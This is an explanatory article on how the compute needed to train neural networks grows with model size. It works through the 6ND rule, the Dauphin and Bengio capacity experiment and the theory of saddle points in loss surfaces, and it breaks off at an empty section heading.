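# Training cost and model size in deep learning, and the role of saddle points

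## What training costs, and four meanings of "faster than linearly"

Deep learning is a family of methods in which a computer adjusts the numbers inside a neural network until the network does some task well, such as recognising objects in photographs or predicting the next word of a text. Over the past two decades, networks have grown much larger, and training them takes far more computation. Yoshua Bengio's *Deep Learning of Representations* (2013) conjectured that computation would grow much faster than linearly with network size, because existing methods would train larger networks less and less efficiently. A year later, he and several colleagues named saddle points as a main obstacle. These are a kind of point where small adjustments to the network's numbers barely change its error. Other researchers have since argued that larger networks are easier to train, or that computation grows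 faster than network size for an unrelated reason, which is that larger networks need more data.

Some of this disagreement is real and some of it comes from people measuring different things under the name of "cost".

### Loss, gradients and curvature

A neural network is a long formula with many adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. The parameter count, N, is the usual measure of a network's size. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) trained language models with N from 768 to 1.5 billion.

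The goal of training is to reduce the loss, a number that measures how wrong the network's outputs are. A language model reads text as tokens (words or parts of words) and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that did come next, averaged over a lot of text. A model that always gives the right token a probability of one quarter has a loss of ln 4, about 1.39.

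The gradient of the loss is a list with one entry per parameter, and each entry is the rate at which the loss rises as that parameter rises. Gradient descent moves every parameter a little way against its entry, over and over:

θ ← θ − η ∇L(θ)

Here θ is all the parameters, ∇L is the gradient, and η is the learning rate, which sets the length of the step. Computing the gradient over all the data before every step would be wasteful, so each step uses a small random sample, called a minibatch, whose gradient is a noisy estimate of the full one. A standard run by Kaplan and colleagues took 250,000 steps, each on 512 sequences of 1,024 tokens. The total number of training tokens, D, was therefore 131 billion. Their dataset held only about 23 billion tokens, so the model went through it nearly six times, and D counts every pass.

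The gradient gives the slope of the loss, and the second derivatives give the curvature, which is how the slope changes from place to place. The Hessian is the table of all the second derivatives, with one row and one column per parameter. For a billion parameters it has 10¹⁸ entries, too many to write out in practice. Its eigenvalues are the curvatures along a particular set of perpendicular directions, one per parameter. The loss curves upward along a direction with a positive eigenvalue, like the inside of a bowl, and downward along one with a negative eigenvalue, like the top of a hill.

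At a critical point the gradient is zero, and gradient descent has nowhere to go. If every eigenvalue there is positive, the point is a minimum, at least locally. If some are positive and some negative, it is a saddle point. The simplest case has two parameters:

f(x, y) = 5x² − y²

The gradient is (10x, −2y), which is zero at the origin. The Hessian's eigenvalues are 10 and −2, so the loss rises from the origin along x and falls along y. The index of a critical point is the fraction of its Hessian eigenvalues that are negative, which here is one half.

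Start gradient descent at x = 1, y = 0.001 with a learning rate of 0.1. The first step takes x straight to zero, and the loss drops from 5 to almost exactly 0. After that it seems to stop. The value of y is growing by 20 percent a step, but from so small a start that it needs 38 steps to reach 1. A stretch in which the loss hardly changes is a plateau. Eventually this one ends, unless y began at exactly zero, in which case gradient descent stays at the saddle for good. (A plateau doesn't require a saddle. A long gentle slope with no critical point on it looks the same on a training curve.)

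### Why a stretched bowl takes more steps

Changing one sign in the example turns the saddle into a bowl, 5x² + y², with curvatures 10 and 2. The ratio of the largest curvature to the smallest, here 5, is the condition number. It matters because the same learning rate has to work in both directions.

Each step multiplies x by 1 − 10η and y by 1 − 2η. If η exceeds 0.2, the factor for x drops below −1, so x overshoots the bottom by more each time and the run blows up. The steep direction therefore caps the learning rate, and the shallow direction has to make do with what the cap allows. At η = 0.1, x reaches the bottom in one step while y shrinks by only a fifth per step. Making the bowl steeper in x alone, and lowering the learning rate to match, gives this:

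| Loss | Condition number | Learning rate | y shrinks per step by | Steps until y is 1,000 times smaller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5x² + y² | 5 | 0.1 | 20% | 31 |
| 50x² + y² | 50 | 0.01 | 2% | 342 |
| 500x² + y² | 500 | 0.001 | 0.2% | 3,451 |

The y direction is the same in every row. The best possible fixed learning rate roughly halves the step counts, but a condition number ten times larger still takes ten times as many steps. Bengio gives the general rule that gradient descent in a quadratic bowl takes time roughly proportional to the condition number. If the condition number of real networks grew with N, the number of steps would grow with it.

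In theory, dividing each component of the gradient by the curvature in its direction makes all three bowls round, so a single step reaches the bottom. Preconditioned optimisers rescale the gradient in a similar way. Exact rescaling needs the whole Hessian, which is infeasible for large models, so practical methods approximate the rescaling. Adam, which Kaplan and colleagues used for most of their runs, scales each parameter's step using a running average of the size of its recent gradients.

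### Counting the operations

Training compute, C, is the number of additions and multiplications in a training run. For a standard language model, a short argument gives a good estimate of C.

In the forward pass the network turns tokens into predictions. Each weight multiplies one incoming number, and the product joins a running sum. That is two operations per weight per token, or 2N. The backward pass then computes the gradient, working from the loss back through the layers. At every layer it needs two products, each about as large as the forward one: how the loss changes with the layer's weights (which is what the update needs) and how it changes with the layer's inputs (which the layer below needs in order to continue). That makes 4N. So a token costs 6N operations, and the whole run costs

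C ≈ 6ND

*CWM* (2025), the technical report on an open-weight language model for code, sets the derivation out in this way, and *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper on GPT-3, gets the same figure by tripling the cost of the forward pass. Kaplan and colleagues write it as 6NBS, with B tokens per step and S steps. This form is useful because it shows where the condition number would enter. A network that needs more steps at the same batch size processes more tokens, and pays for them, although each token costs what it did before. (The update of the parameters adds only a handful of operations per parameter per step. Against half a million tokens in a batch, that is nothing.)

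Training a model with 1 billion parameters on 20 billion tokens takes 6 × 10⁹ × (2 × 10¹⁰) = 1.2 × 10²⁰ operations, or about 33 hours on a machine that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second. Doubling the parameters doubles the number of operations, and doubling both parameters and tokens quadruples it to 4.8 × 10²⁰.

The rule omits attention, the part of a language model that compares each token with the ones before it. These comparisons use no weights, so they aren't reflected in N, and their number grows with the context, the length of text the model reads at once. They take about 6SdL operations per token, where S is the context length, d the width of the model and L its number of layers. Since a standard model has about 12Ld² parameters, attention adds a fraction S/(12d) to the 6N. For a 48-layer model of width 1,600, which has about 1.5 billion parameters, a context of 1,024 tokens adds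 5 percent. With a context of 131,072 tokens, the maximum for *CWM*, the comparisons in the same model would take nearly seven times as many operations as everything else. Attention can therefore outweigh large differences in model size. *Pixel-Resolved Long-Context Learning for Turbulence at Exascale* (2025) estimates that, given the same amount of data, a 5-million-parameter model reading sequences of a million tokens takes about as much compute to train as a 1-billion-parameter model reading sequences of 57,000.

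N can also be counted in different ways. The table that converts input tokens into numbers holds many parameters, but using it is a lookup that takes almost no arithmetic, so Kaplan and colleagues left it out. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) also leave it out, but they count the table that converts numbers back into tokens and add an allowance for attention, which keeps the rule exact. They tried six ways of counting on models with at least 4 million parameters, and each gave a reasonable fit.

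A bigger exception is the mixture-of-experts model. Instead of one large block of weights, each layer has many smaller blocks, called experts, and a small router picks a few of them for each token. The 6ND rule counts every parameter as active on every token, so *LLaDA MoE v2* (2026), a study of how such models scale, instead counts the operations the model actually performs per token. Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Greater Leverage*, trained a model with 17.5 billion parameters, of which 0.85 billion are active for any one token. Using the total in 6ND would overstate its training compute about twentyfold. On the same trillion tokens, the model slightly outperformed an ordinary model of 6.1 billion parameters with a seventh of the compute. Because the "size" of these models can mean either total or active parameters, a statement about how compute grows with size needs to specify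 which.

### Four questions about growth

Suppose somebody claims that the cost of training grows faster than linearly with the size of the model. The claim could answer any of four questions:

1. How does the cost of processing one token grow with N?
2. How does the cost of reaching one chosen level of loss grow with N?
3. How does the compute-optimal cost grow, meaning the budget for which a given N is the best choice?
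4. How much compute does each further equal gain in performance take?

A worked example separates them. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, fitted the losses of over 400 language models with the formula

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that even a perfect model would have, since text is not fully predictable. The second term is the penalty for having finitely many parameters, and the third is the penalty for training on finitely many tokens. To keep the arithmetic easy, we use round numbers instead of the fitted ones. We set both exponents to one third and choose A and B so that 1 billion parameters and 20 billion tokens are the best use of 1.2 × 10²⁰ operations. Each penalty then contributes half of the excess over E, and we call that excess 1. We now compare this model with one that has 10 billion parameters.

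**Compute per token** is 6N floating-point operations, where N is the number of parameters, so the larger model needs ten times as much compute per token. For ordinary models with moderate contexts, this growth is linear and doesn't depend on how optimisation behaves.

**Compute to a fixed loss.** The larger model has a smaller size penalty, so it can reach an excess of 1 with a larger training penalty. It needs 5.5 billion tokens instead of 20 billion, but it uses 3.3 × 10²⁰ operations, which is 2.8 times the compute for ten times the size. A model of 500 million parameters needs 49 billion tokens and 23 percent more compute than the 1-billion-parameter model. One of 125 million never reaches the target, because its size penalty alone uses up the whole excess. So as model size grows, the compute required starts out infinite, falls to a minimum, then rises. Kaplan and colleagues found a curve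 of this shape in their own fits. Any model between 0.6 and 2.2 times the best size reached the target with at most about 20 percent extra compute, and the one at 2.2 times took 45 percent fewer steps. Kaplan and colleagues warn against trusting the equation for very large models, where it would have to describe the first moments of training.

The comparison depends heavily on the target excess. The 10-billion-parameter model reaches an excess of 0.46 when trained on 200 billion tokens. If that is the target, the 1-billion-parameter model can't reach it with any amount of training, because its size penalty alone is 0.5. By that standard, the larger model takes less compute to train.

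**Compute-optimal cost.** Each model is trained with the compute budget for which its size is optimal, so the loss varies between models. With equal exponents, the optimal number of tokens is proportional to N, so a model with ten times the parameters is trained on ten times the tokens and uses a hundred times the compute. Hoffmann and colleagues project nearly the same increase, from 1.21 × 10²⁰ operations for 1 billion parameters to 1.23 × 10²² for 10 billion.

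**Compute per equal gain.** The compute needed for each equal gain can be described without N. Lourie and colleagues calculate that when parameters and tokens are in their best proportion, the excess loss falls as C raised to the power −αβ/(α + β). With both exponents at one third, the power is −1/6, so each halving of the excess takes 2⁶ = 64 times the compute. This multiplier stays the same if an equal gain means a halving, but it grows if an equal gain means a fixed amount: lowering the excess from 1.0 to 0.9 takes 1.9 times the compute, and from 0.5 to 0.4 takes 3.8 times. The fit of Kaplan and colleagues has no floor E and a much smaller exponent, about 0.05, so ten times the compute lowers the loss by 11 percent.

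| Question | Result in the example | Compared with linear growth |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per token, 1 to 10 billion parameters | 10 times | equal |
| Cost to an excess loss of 1, same models | 2.8 times | slower |
| Cost to an excess loss of 0.46, same models | from impossible to possible | no ratio exists |
| Compute-optimal cost, same models | 100 times | faster |
| Each halving of the excess loss | 64 times | not a question about N |

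All of these answers come from one formula, in which larger networks are no harder to optimise. Its training penalty, B/D^β, is the same at every N, so a token of training reduces the penalty as much in a large network as in a small one. If larger networks did train less efficiently, whether because of a rising condition number or long waits at saddle points, B would have to grow with N, or β to shrink, and the compute needed to reach a fixed loss would rise more steeply than the 2.8 in the table. Bengio's wording, that larger models would be trained "to capture correspondingly more information", suggests a loss target that changes with size, as in the compute-optimal comparison. But a comparison at fixed loss is better suited to detecting the inefficient training he gave as the reason.

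## The case that larger networks are trained less efficiently

Bengio's conjecture is part of a longer argument about how to get from recognising handwritten digits to understanding scenes and language. Bengio expected networks for these harder tasks to need far more parameters, because the tasks require vast knowledge and because larger models had kept doing better in experiments. Datasets were growing even faster than models. With that much data, a network's error on new examples becomes similar to its error on training examples, so if it still does badly, the likely cause is that it fails to fit the training data.

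A single computer would be too slow for such tasks even if the compute they required grew only linearly with their difficulty, and Bengio thought it would grow "much worse than linearly". The probable reason he gave was that a larger network has more interactions between its parameters, which raise the condition number. He gave no exponent for this growth. If the condition number grew in proportion to N, a network ten times larger would need ten times as many steps, each taking ten times the compute, and so 100 times the compute to reach the same loss. If it grew with the square root of N, the network would need about 32 times the compute.

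Using more machines wouldn't easily make up for the extra steps. Hardware was getting faster mostly by doing more calculations at once, but the steps of gradient descent have to run one after another.

The conjecture is about "our current ways of training deep networks", so it does not rule out a better method. Bengio's main evidence was one experiment he had just carried out with Yann Dauphin.

### An earlier comparison with K-means

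*Big Neural Networks Waste Capacity* (Dauphin and Bengio, 2013) starts from an earlier result in *An Analysis of Single-Layer Networks in Unsupervised Feature Learning* (Coates, Lee and Ng, 2011), which compared several ways of learning features from small patches of photographs. Two of the methods, sparse auto-encoders and sparse restricted Boltzmann machines, are neural networks that learn without labels. Another, K-means, sorts the patches into K groups and describes a new patch by how close it is to the centre of each group. For each method, a simple classifier then used the features to label whole images.

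On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, K-means with 1,600 features classified 77.9 percent of the test images correctly. The auto-encoder reached 73.4 percent and the Boltzmann machine 72.4 percent. K-means with 4,000 features reached 79.6 percent. Dauphin and Bengio took this to mean that the neural methods soon stop benefiting from added capacity, while K-means continues to benefit.

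The results don't quite support that. All the methods generally improved as the number of features rose from 100 to 1,600. Coates and colleagues tried 4,000 features only with K-means, and the increase from 1,600 raised accuracy by just 1.7 percentage points, which is also a diminishing return. The K-means lead also depended on how the distances were turned into features. A cruder version that records only the nearest group scored 68.6 percent, below both neural networks. Because a full search would have taken too much computation, Coates and colleagues tuned the neural methods once for each patch size, not for each number of features.

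Above all, these are accuracies on images held out of training. A method can do badly on them because its optimiser failed or because what it learned doesn't carry over to new images, and the comparison can't tell the two apart. (Bengio's essay cites the same paper as evidence that larger models work better.)

### The ImageNet experiment

Dauphin and Bengio therefore measured error on the training set. They used the 2010 ImageNet challenge dataset, which has 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 categories. Their networks were trained on precomputed features supplied by the organisers instead of raw pixels. These features were based on a hand-designed description of each image's patches and a vocabulary of 1,000 "visual words", which K-means had found by grouping similar patches.

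The network had one hidden layer. Each hidden unit takes a weighted sum of the inputs and applies the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), which gives a number between 0 and 1. An output layer turns these numbers into a probability for every category. Dauphin and Bengio tried 1,000, 2,000, 5,000, 7,000, 10,000 and 15,000 hidden units. With one input per visual word, each hidden unit has about 1,000 incoming weights and 1,000 outgoing weights, so the networks had from about 2 million to about 30 million parameters.

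Dauphin and Bengio trained every network for 300 epochs, or passes through the training set, which they considered enough for convergence. For each network size, they tried starting learning rates of 0.1 and 0.01 and kept the one that gave the lower training error. They cut the rate by 5 percent at a time during training. They used no regularisation, which discourages a network from fitting its training data too closely, because it would have interfered with the experiment. An image counted as an error if the right category was missing from the network's top five guesses. Runs took between 10 and 28 hours.

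Training error fell as the networks grew. Dauphin and Bengio measured the number of training errors removed per added hidden unit, which they called the return on investment. It dropped about tenfold between 1,000 and 2,000 units and was below one beyond 5,000 units.

Removing one error per added hidden unit is a meaningful threshold because a trivial method achieves it. For each image the network gets wrong, the method adds a hidden unit, copies the image into the unit's incoming weights so that it responds to that image alone, and connects the unit to the right category. Bengio called this "brain-dead" memorisation. Beyond 5,000 units, gradient descent did worse, removing fewer than one error per added unit.

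Growing from 5,000 units to 15,000 would let the memoriser correct 10,000 more images, only 0.8 percent of the training set. The trained networks gained less than that from about 20 million additional parameters.

### Why a falling return proves little

Dauphin and Bengio wrote that the return from each added unit should ideally be close to constant, and they read its rapid fall as a failure of gradient descent. But it would be strange for every unit to remove the same number of errors, because the training error would then fall in a straight line to zero. Error curves usually flatten long before that, and the optimiser need not be the cause. The first units pick up patterns that many images share, and later ones are left with rarer patterns.

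Suppose that optimisation is perfect and that the training error of the best network with H hidden units follows a power law:

error(H) = A·H^(−α)

The return per unit is the rate at which this falls as H grows:

return(H) = αA·H^(−(1+α))

The return on each added unit falls faster than the error does, whatever the value of α. With α at one half, the return is 58 times lower at 15,000 units than at 1,000, even if the optimiser never fails. In the loss formula of Hoffmann and colleagues, each added parameter also reduces the size penalty by less than the one before, although the formula treats large and small networks as equally trainable.

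*An empirical study of the relation between network architecture and complexity* (2019) also found diminishing returns in ResNets, a later and much deeper kind of image network. The effect was more pronounced on more complex datasets. In absolute terms, though, the more complex problems seemed to gain more from larger models.

How fast the return falls could still be informative. Under a power law, doubling the number of units has these effects:

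| α | Training error falls by | Return per unit shrinks by a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 7% | 2.1 |
| 0.5 | 29% | 2.8 |
| 1 | 50% | 4 |
| 2.3 | 80% | 10 |

A tenfold drop between 1,000 and 2,000 units is therefore steeper than a power law with a modest exponent allows. A power law would produce that drop only if each doubling removed four fifths of the errors, and networks that improved so quickly would give little cause for concern. Something other than a simple power law was probably at work. It is hard to say more, because a slope estimated from six network sizes is rough, particularly at the small end, and because errors in the top five guesses are a coarser measure than the loss that training reduces.

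*Predicting Parameters in Deep Learning*, published the same year, gave a different kind of evidence for wasted capacity. In the best case, knowing a few of a network's weights was enough to predict more than 95 percent of them without any drop in accuracy. This result is consistent with large networks leaving much of their capacity unused, but it is equally consistent with the parameter count overstating their capacity, because many weights are bound to resemble one another. If the second explanation is right, a better optimiser would recover little.

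### Why the memorisation baseline is harder to dismiss

The power-law argument doesn't account for the second finding. As long as errors remain, an added unit can memorise an example the network gets wrong, so the best network with one more unit makes at least one error fewer. A return of less than one error per added unit therefore means that training failed to find a solution that someone could have constructed by hand.

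(There is a small catch. A sigmoid unit responds to everything on one side of a plane, so it can single out an image only if some plane cuts that image off from all the others. This is always possible when the inputs are distinct and scaled to the same length. Otherwise there can be exceptions.)

This argument applies only to training error. A memorising unit does not help on new images, and a network that did not memorise might do better on them. But Dauphin and Bengio had removed regularisation and chosen their settings for training error alone, so the large networks fell short by that measure.

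A rough estimate of capacity supports the same conclusion. Naming one of 1,000 categories takes about 10 bits, so the labels of all 1.2 million images amount to 12 million bits. The network with 15,000 units had about 30 million weights, so it seems unlikely that it lacked the capacity to store the labels.

The evidence would be stronger still if larger networks had higher training error than smaller ones. A large network can always imitate a small one by setting the outgoing weights of its spare units to zero, so a higher training error would mean that optimisation had failed, and a power law could not explain it. An earlier version of *Big Neural Networks Waste Capacity*, from January 2013, reported in its abstract that this sometimes happened. The final version, from March, mentions only "highly diminishing returns".

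### More interactions, more curvature

Dauphin and Bengio's first explanation was ill-conditioning, meaning a high condition number. Gradient descent changes all the parameters at once, but each entry of the gradient describes the effect of moving one parameter while the others stay fixed. The off-diagonal entries of the Hessian measure the interactions this leaves out, namely how much moving one parameter changes the gradient on another. Networks with more hidden units have more pairs of parameters that can interact in this way.

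A simplified case shows how the condition number can grow with the number of units. Suppose a network has a single output, a weighted sum of H hidden units, and the loss is half the squared error. Suppose also that each unit's value averages 0.5 over the images, as a sigmoid's does when its input hovers around zero, and varies independently of the others with a variance of 0.01. The Hessian for the output weights then has 0.26 on the diagonal and 0.25 everywhere else.

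If all the weights rise together, their effects add up, so the curvature is 0.25H + 0.01 in that direction and 0.01 in every other. The condition number is therefore 25H + 1, which is about 25,000 for 1,000 units and 375,000 for 15,000.

This is the mechanism Bengio had in mind, and here it makes the number of steps grow in proportion to the number of units. It is also easy to remove. Subtracting 0.5 from every unit's value makes the off-diagonal entries zero, and the condition number is then 1 for any number of units.

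The real network had a thousand outputs, a different loss and a hidden layer that was also learning, so its numbers would be different. But the simplified case makes it doubtful that size alone raises the condition number, since the choice of unit can cause the rise. Bengio mentioned remedies for this, including an old recommendation to centre and normalise a network's inputs and more recent work that extended it to hidden layers. He also credited rectifiers, units that output max(0, x), with some of the recent success in training deep networks. A network built with them had just cut the error on the ImageNet challenge from 26.1 to 15.3 percent. The sigmoid networks in the experiment were already old-fashioned, and large networks in general may not have shared their problems.

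### Three hundred epochs and two learning rates

Bengio's summary of the experiment includes the important condition "given a fixed number of training iterations". In 300 epochs, gradient descent processes each image 300 times. To distinguish an image from a nearly identical one in another category, a sigmoid unit must switch from off to on over a very small difference in its input. This requires large weights, which take time to grow from small initial values, whereas the memoriser sets them in one step. Once 5,000 units have learned the common patterns, the remaining errors may mostly be on images like these, which a network of any size would learn slowly.

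Longer runs could have shown whether the large networks were stuck or only slow. Dauphin and Bengio reported that the training curves for networks with more than 5,000 units all converged towards the same point. But a flat curve doesn't prove that training has finished. When the loss is much steeper in some directions than in others, the curve also flattens while gradient descent is still far from the minimum.

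The conjecture is about speed, so slow training would support it. But the experiment did not measure how the number of epochs needed to reach a given error changes with network size. The closest evidence is that the largest networks all reached about the same training error after 300 epochs. The network with 15,000 units was about twice the size of the one with 7,000 and used about twice as many operations, so the number of operations needed to reach that error grew roughly linearly with size. The growth is worse than linear only if a larger network has to reach a lower error, and the experiment gives no rate for that case because the larger networks' error was barely lower.

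The learning rates are another weak point. Bengio described the training as "well-optimized", but that is too generous when the starting value was chosen from only two options, 0.1 and 0.01. If the steepest curvature rises with the number of units, as it does in the simplified case, the highest workable learning rate falls. A large network for which 0.1 is slightly too high would have to use 0.01, and would then need about ten times as many steps as a small network that can still use 0.1. Part of its disadvantage would come from the gap between the two values. Cutting the rate during a run reduces this effect, but it takes 45 cuts of 5 percent to get from 0.1 to 0.01.

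The result is also in some tension with Bengio's warning, in the same essay, that the top two layers of a deep network can easily overfit if the top hidden layer is large enough. For this reason he didn't regard training error alone as a good test of optimisation in deep networks. A network with one hidden layer has only those two layers. Perhaps 15,000 units wasn't large enough for 1.2 million images. *In Search of the Real Inductive Bias* (2014) reported zero training error with 32 hidden units on an easier task, recognising handwritten digits. Dauphin and Bengio expected deeper networks to do worse, but they didn't test any.

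The experiment is decent evidence that one kind of network, trained in one way for a limited time, made poor use of its extra units, but it gives little support to a general claim about how the compute needed for training grows with network size.

Dauphin and Bengio also left the cause open. Besides ill-conditioning, they suggested local minima, of which larger networks have more, and called for tests to tell the two apart. In principle, gradient descent will overcome ill-conditioning if it takes enough steps, but no number of steps will get it out of a local minimum.

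Neither they nor Bengio, in his essay, blamed saddle points, although the essay describes something very like one. When several hidden units do the same job, they receive the same signals and so keep doing the same job. Bengio called this a fixed point that doesn't attract, with a very flat surface around it, and noted that gradient descent can take a long time to separate such units. Networks that start with small weights even move towards this point from a distance, because all their units first learn the easiest part of the task. The gradient is zero at such a point, but gradient descent leaves it after a nudge, so it can't be a minimum. A year later, Bengio, Dauphin and their colleagues argued that points like this were the main obstacle.

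## The case that saddle points are the obstacle

Training often seems to stop while the loss is still high. The usual explanation was that gradient descent had reached a local minimum with an error far above the lowest possible. In two papers, Bengio, Dauphin and several colleagues blamed saddle points instead. *On the saddle point problem for non-convex optimization* (Pascanu et al., 2014) set out the argument and tested it on very small networks. *Identifying and attacking the saddle point problem in high-dimensional non-convex optimization* (Dauphin et al., 2014) added larger experiments.

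Researchers who saw saddle points as the obstacle argued that when a loss has many parameters, almost every critical point with a high error is a saddle point. They said these saddle points are surrounded by plateaus, which gradient descent crosses so slowly that it appears to have stopped.

### Why minima become rare

At a minimum, all N curvatures are positive. Suppose each curvature were independently positive or negative, with both equally likely. With two parameters, a quarter of critical points would be minima, a quarter would be maxima and half would be saddle points. With 100 parameters, one critical point in 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, would be a minimum.

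Unlike independent coin tosses, the curvatures depend on each other, because they are the eigenvalues of one matrix. The eigenvalues of a random symmetric matrix tend to be spaced apart, so they are very unlikely to all fall on one side of zero. Dean and Majumdar, in *Large Deviations of Extreme Eigenvalues of Random Matrices*, calculated that the chance of this for an N×N matrix falls roughly as e^(−0.27N²), far faster than for coin tosses. Rowan (2025), in *Nonlinear discretizations and Newton's method*, generated 100,000 random 140×140 matrices, and none had eigenvalues all of the same sign. But Rowan calls this a rough model of a loss surface. A squared error can't fall below zero, so there has to be a minimum somewhere, and the Hessian there has no negative eigenvalues.

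A random surface is a better model than a random matrix. On a Gaussian random surface, the heights at any set of points follow a joint normal distribution, and nearby points have similar heights. Bray and Dean (2006), in *The statistics of critical points of Gaussian fields on large-dimensional spaces*, calculated the average number of critical points on such a surface. Its curvatures in different directions tend to rise and fall together, so they are much more likely to all be positive than in an unconstrained random matrix. Bray and Dean's formulas imply that the fraction of critical points that are minima is about e^(−N).

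| Model of the curvatures | Chance that all are positive | With 100 parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Independent coin tosses | 2^(−N) | 1 in 10³⁰ |
| Random symmetric matrix | e^(−0.27N²) | 1 in 10¹¹⁹³ |
| Gaussian random surface | e^(−N) | 1 in 10⁴³ |

So the coin-toss picture gets the reason wrong but comes much closer to the random surface than the random matrix does.

### How curvature changes with error

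The chance that a critical point is a minimum also depends on its height. At a critical point on Bray and Dean's surface, a histogram of the eigenvalues has the shape of a semicircle. The semicircle's width is fixed, but its centre is further to the right at lower points. At average height the centre is at zero, so half the eigenvalues are negative. At a certain lower height the left edge reaches zero, and below that height almost all critical points are minima.

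The index, the fraction of negative curvatures, is the part of the semicircle to the left of zero:

index = (arccos h − h√(1 − h²)) / π

Here h measures how far down the point lies, from 0 at average height to 1 at the threshold. The table also gives the share of directions that are nearly flat, meaning that their curvature differs from zero by at most 1 percent of the semicircle's radius.

| h | Index | Nearly flat directions |
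|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1.3% |
| 0.25 | 34% | 1.2% |
| 0.5 | 20% | 1.1% |
| 0.75 | 7% | 0.8% |
| 0.9 | 2% | 0.6% |
| 1 | 0% | 0.1% |

The index of a critical point is the fraction of directions in which the surface curves downward. It rises with error, and in high dimensions very few critical points lie far from this curve. Nearly flat directions cause the plateaus. On a surface with a million parameters, a critical point with average error has about 13,000 nearly flat directions.

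Dauphin and colleagues concluded that local minima probably have errors very close to that of the global minimum. Bray and Dean's calculation supports a slightly weaker claim, because the threshold depends on how rough the surface is and not on how large a region it covers, whereas a larger region tends to have a deeper lowest point. In general, most minima lie above the threshold, although saddle points vastly outnumber them there.

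Having many parameters doesn't guarantee many saddle points either. *Replica Symmetry Breaking Condition Exposed by Random Matrix Calculation of Landscape Complexity*, by Fyodorov and Williams, adds a smooth bowl to the random surface. If the bowl is steeper than a critical value set by the surface's roughness, the average number of critical points no longer grows exponentially with the number of parameters. At half the critical steepness and with 100 parameters, their formulas give about 6 × 10¹³ critical points, roughly 900 of which are minima or very nearly so. These are averages, which a few unusual surfaces can dominate, and Fyodorov and Williams considered the typical numbers hardly possible to calculate.

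*Landscape k-complexity of isotropic centered Gaussian fields* (2025) describes the lowest part of such surfaces in more detail, as a series of layers. The bottom layer contains only minima, the next also contains saddle points with one downward direction, and so on upwards.

This theory concerns random surfaces, but a network's loss is not random in this way, so Dauphin and colleagues also drew on theory about networks. Baldi and Hornik had shown in 1989 that the loss of a network with one linear hidden layer has saddle points but no poor local minima. In 1995, Saad and Solla studied a network learning to imitate another network. Its hidden units at first all did much the same job, and learning hardly progressed until they began to differ, as in Bengio's 2013 description. The network leaves this stage along a direction of negative curvature.

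### Three optimisers at one saddle

Close to a saddle point, gradient descent goes the right way, but its speed in each direction is proportional to the curvature. Adding a third, weakly curved direction to the earlier example makes this clear:

f(x, y, z) = 5x² − y² − 0.01z²

The curvatures are 10, −2 and −0.02. At the earlier learning rate of 0.1, y grows by 20 percent a step but z by only 0.2 percent. Starting from 0.001, z needs 3,458 steps to reach 1. Progress was slow in the stretched bowl for the same reason, except that the bowl's shallow direction curves upward and z curves downward.

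Newton's method, the classic remedy for a stretched bowl, divides the gradient along each eigenvector by the curvature there. Near a saddle, dividing by a negative curvature reverses the step. The gradient along y is −2y and the curvature is −2, so the method subtracts y from y and lands on zero. It also lands on zero along x and z, so one move takes it to the saddle point.

A common fix, called damping, adds a constant to every curvature to make them all positive. In this example the constant has to exceed 2. That makes the step along z much too short, because the method now divides a tiny gradient by about 2 or 3 instead of 0.02.

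Saddle-free Newton divides by the absolute value of the curvature:

Δθ = −|H|⁻¹∇f

The matrix |H| has the same eigenvectors as the Hessian H, but each negative eigenvalue is replaced by its absolute value. Along each eigenvector, the step has the direction of gradient descent and the length of a Newton step. Here x goes to zero in one step, while y and z double at every step.

| Method | Steps for y to grow from 0.001 to 1 | Steps for z to do the same |
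|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent, rate 0.1 | 38 | 3,458 |
| Newton | never | never |
| Newton with damping of 3 | 7 | 1,033 |
| Saddle-free Newton | 10 | 10 |

(On this surface the loss falls for ever along y, so nobody would care about z. On a real one, y would come to rest in some valley while z had hardly moved.)

Textbooks had already suggested taking absolute values. Pascanu and colleagues gave a reason why the resulting step also makes sense far from a critical point. The gradient predicts the change in loss well only over short distances, and the curvature term measures how wrong the prediction becomes. Saddle-free Newton takes the step that lowers the predicted loss most while holding a bound on the curvature term fixed, so it moves farther in directions where the loss surface curves less.

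Rowan's experiments confirm that Newton's method does end up at saddle points. Rowan trained a 140-parameter network to reproduce a sine wave, using the exact Hessian with slight damping and short steps. In nine of ten runs, the network settled on an output of zero everywhere. This is a critical point because the output weights are zero and the last hidden units are uncorrelated with the target. In the run Rowan analysed, most of the Hessian's eigenvalues at this point were close to zero, and the rest were split about evenly between positive and negative. Adam fitted the wave without difficulty, so a saddle point that traps Newton's method may not stop another optimiser.

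### Looking for critical points in small networks

Pascanu and colleagues checked whether the random-surface results hold for neural networks. They used Newton's method to find critical points, because its weakness as a training method, that it converges to critical points of every kind, is useful for this purpose. Their network had one hidden layer, and they shrank images from MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, to 10 × 10 pixels so that they could compute the exact Hessian.

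They first trained the network 20 times with saddle-free Newton, then ran 200 searches with Newton's method. Half the searches started from random weights, and the other half started from a point that one of the training runs had reached within its first 20 epochs, plus a little random noise. Dauphin and colleagues did something similar with shrunken CIFAR-10 photographs, training 100 three-layer networks by gradient descent for 10 to 300 epochs and searching for critical points near their training paths.

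On both datasets the points lay along a rising curve of index against error, as on a random surface. The eigenvalues also shifted to the right as the error fell. But their histogram had a tall peak at zero instead of forming a semicircle, so these networks had far more directions that were nearly flat than the random surface does. That supports the claim about plateaus but weakens the claim that the Gaussian theory explains them, since the exact curve of index against error depends on the semicircle.

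*Random matrix theory and the loss surfaces of neural networks* (Baskerville, 2023) later found a more limited match between real networks and random matrices, at the local scale of the spacing between eigenvalues. This local agreement doesn't determine the overall shape of the histogram, which the index depends on.

Some of the points also weren't quite critical. Pascanu and colleagues shaded each point in their plot by the size of its remaining gradient, to show how far the search was from finishing. Other researchers have since questioned whether such searches find true critical points at all.

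### The one comparison across sizes

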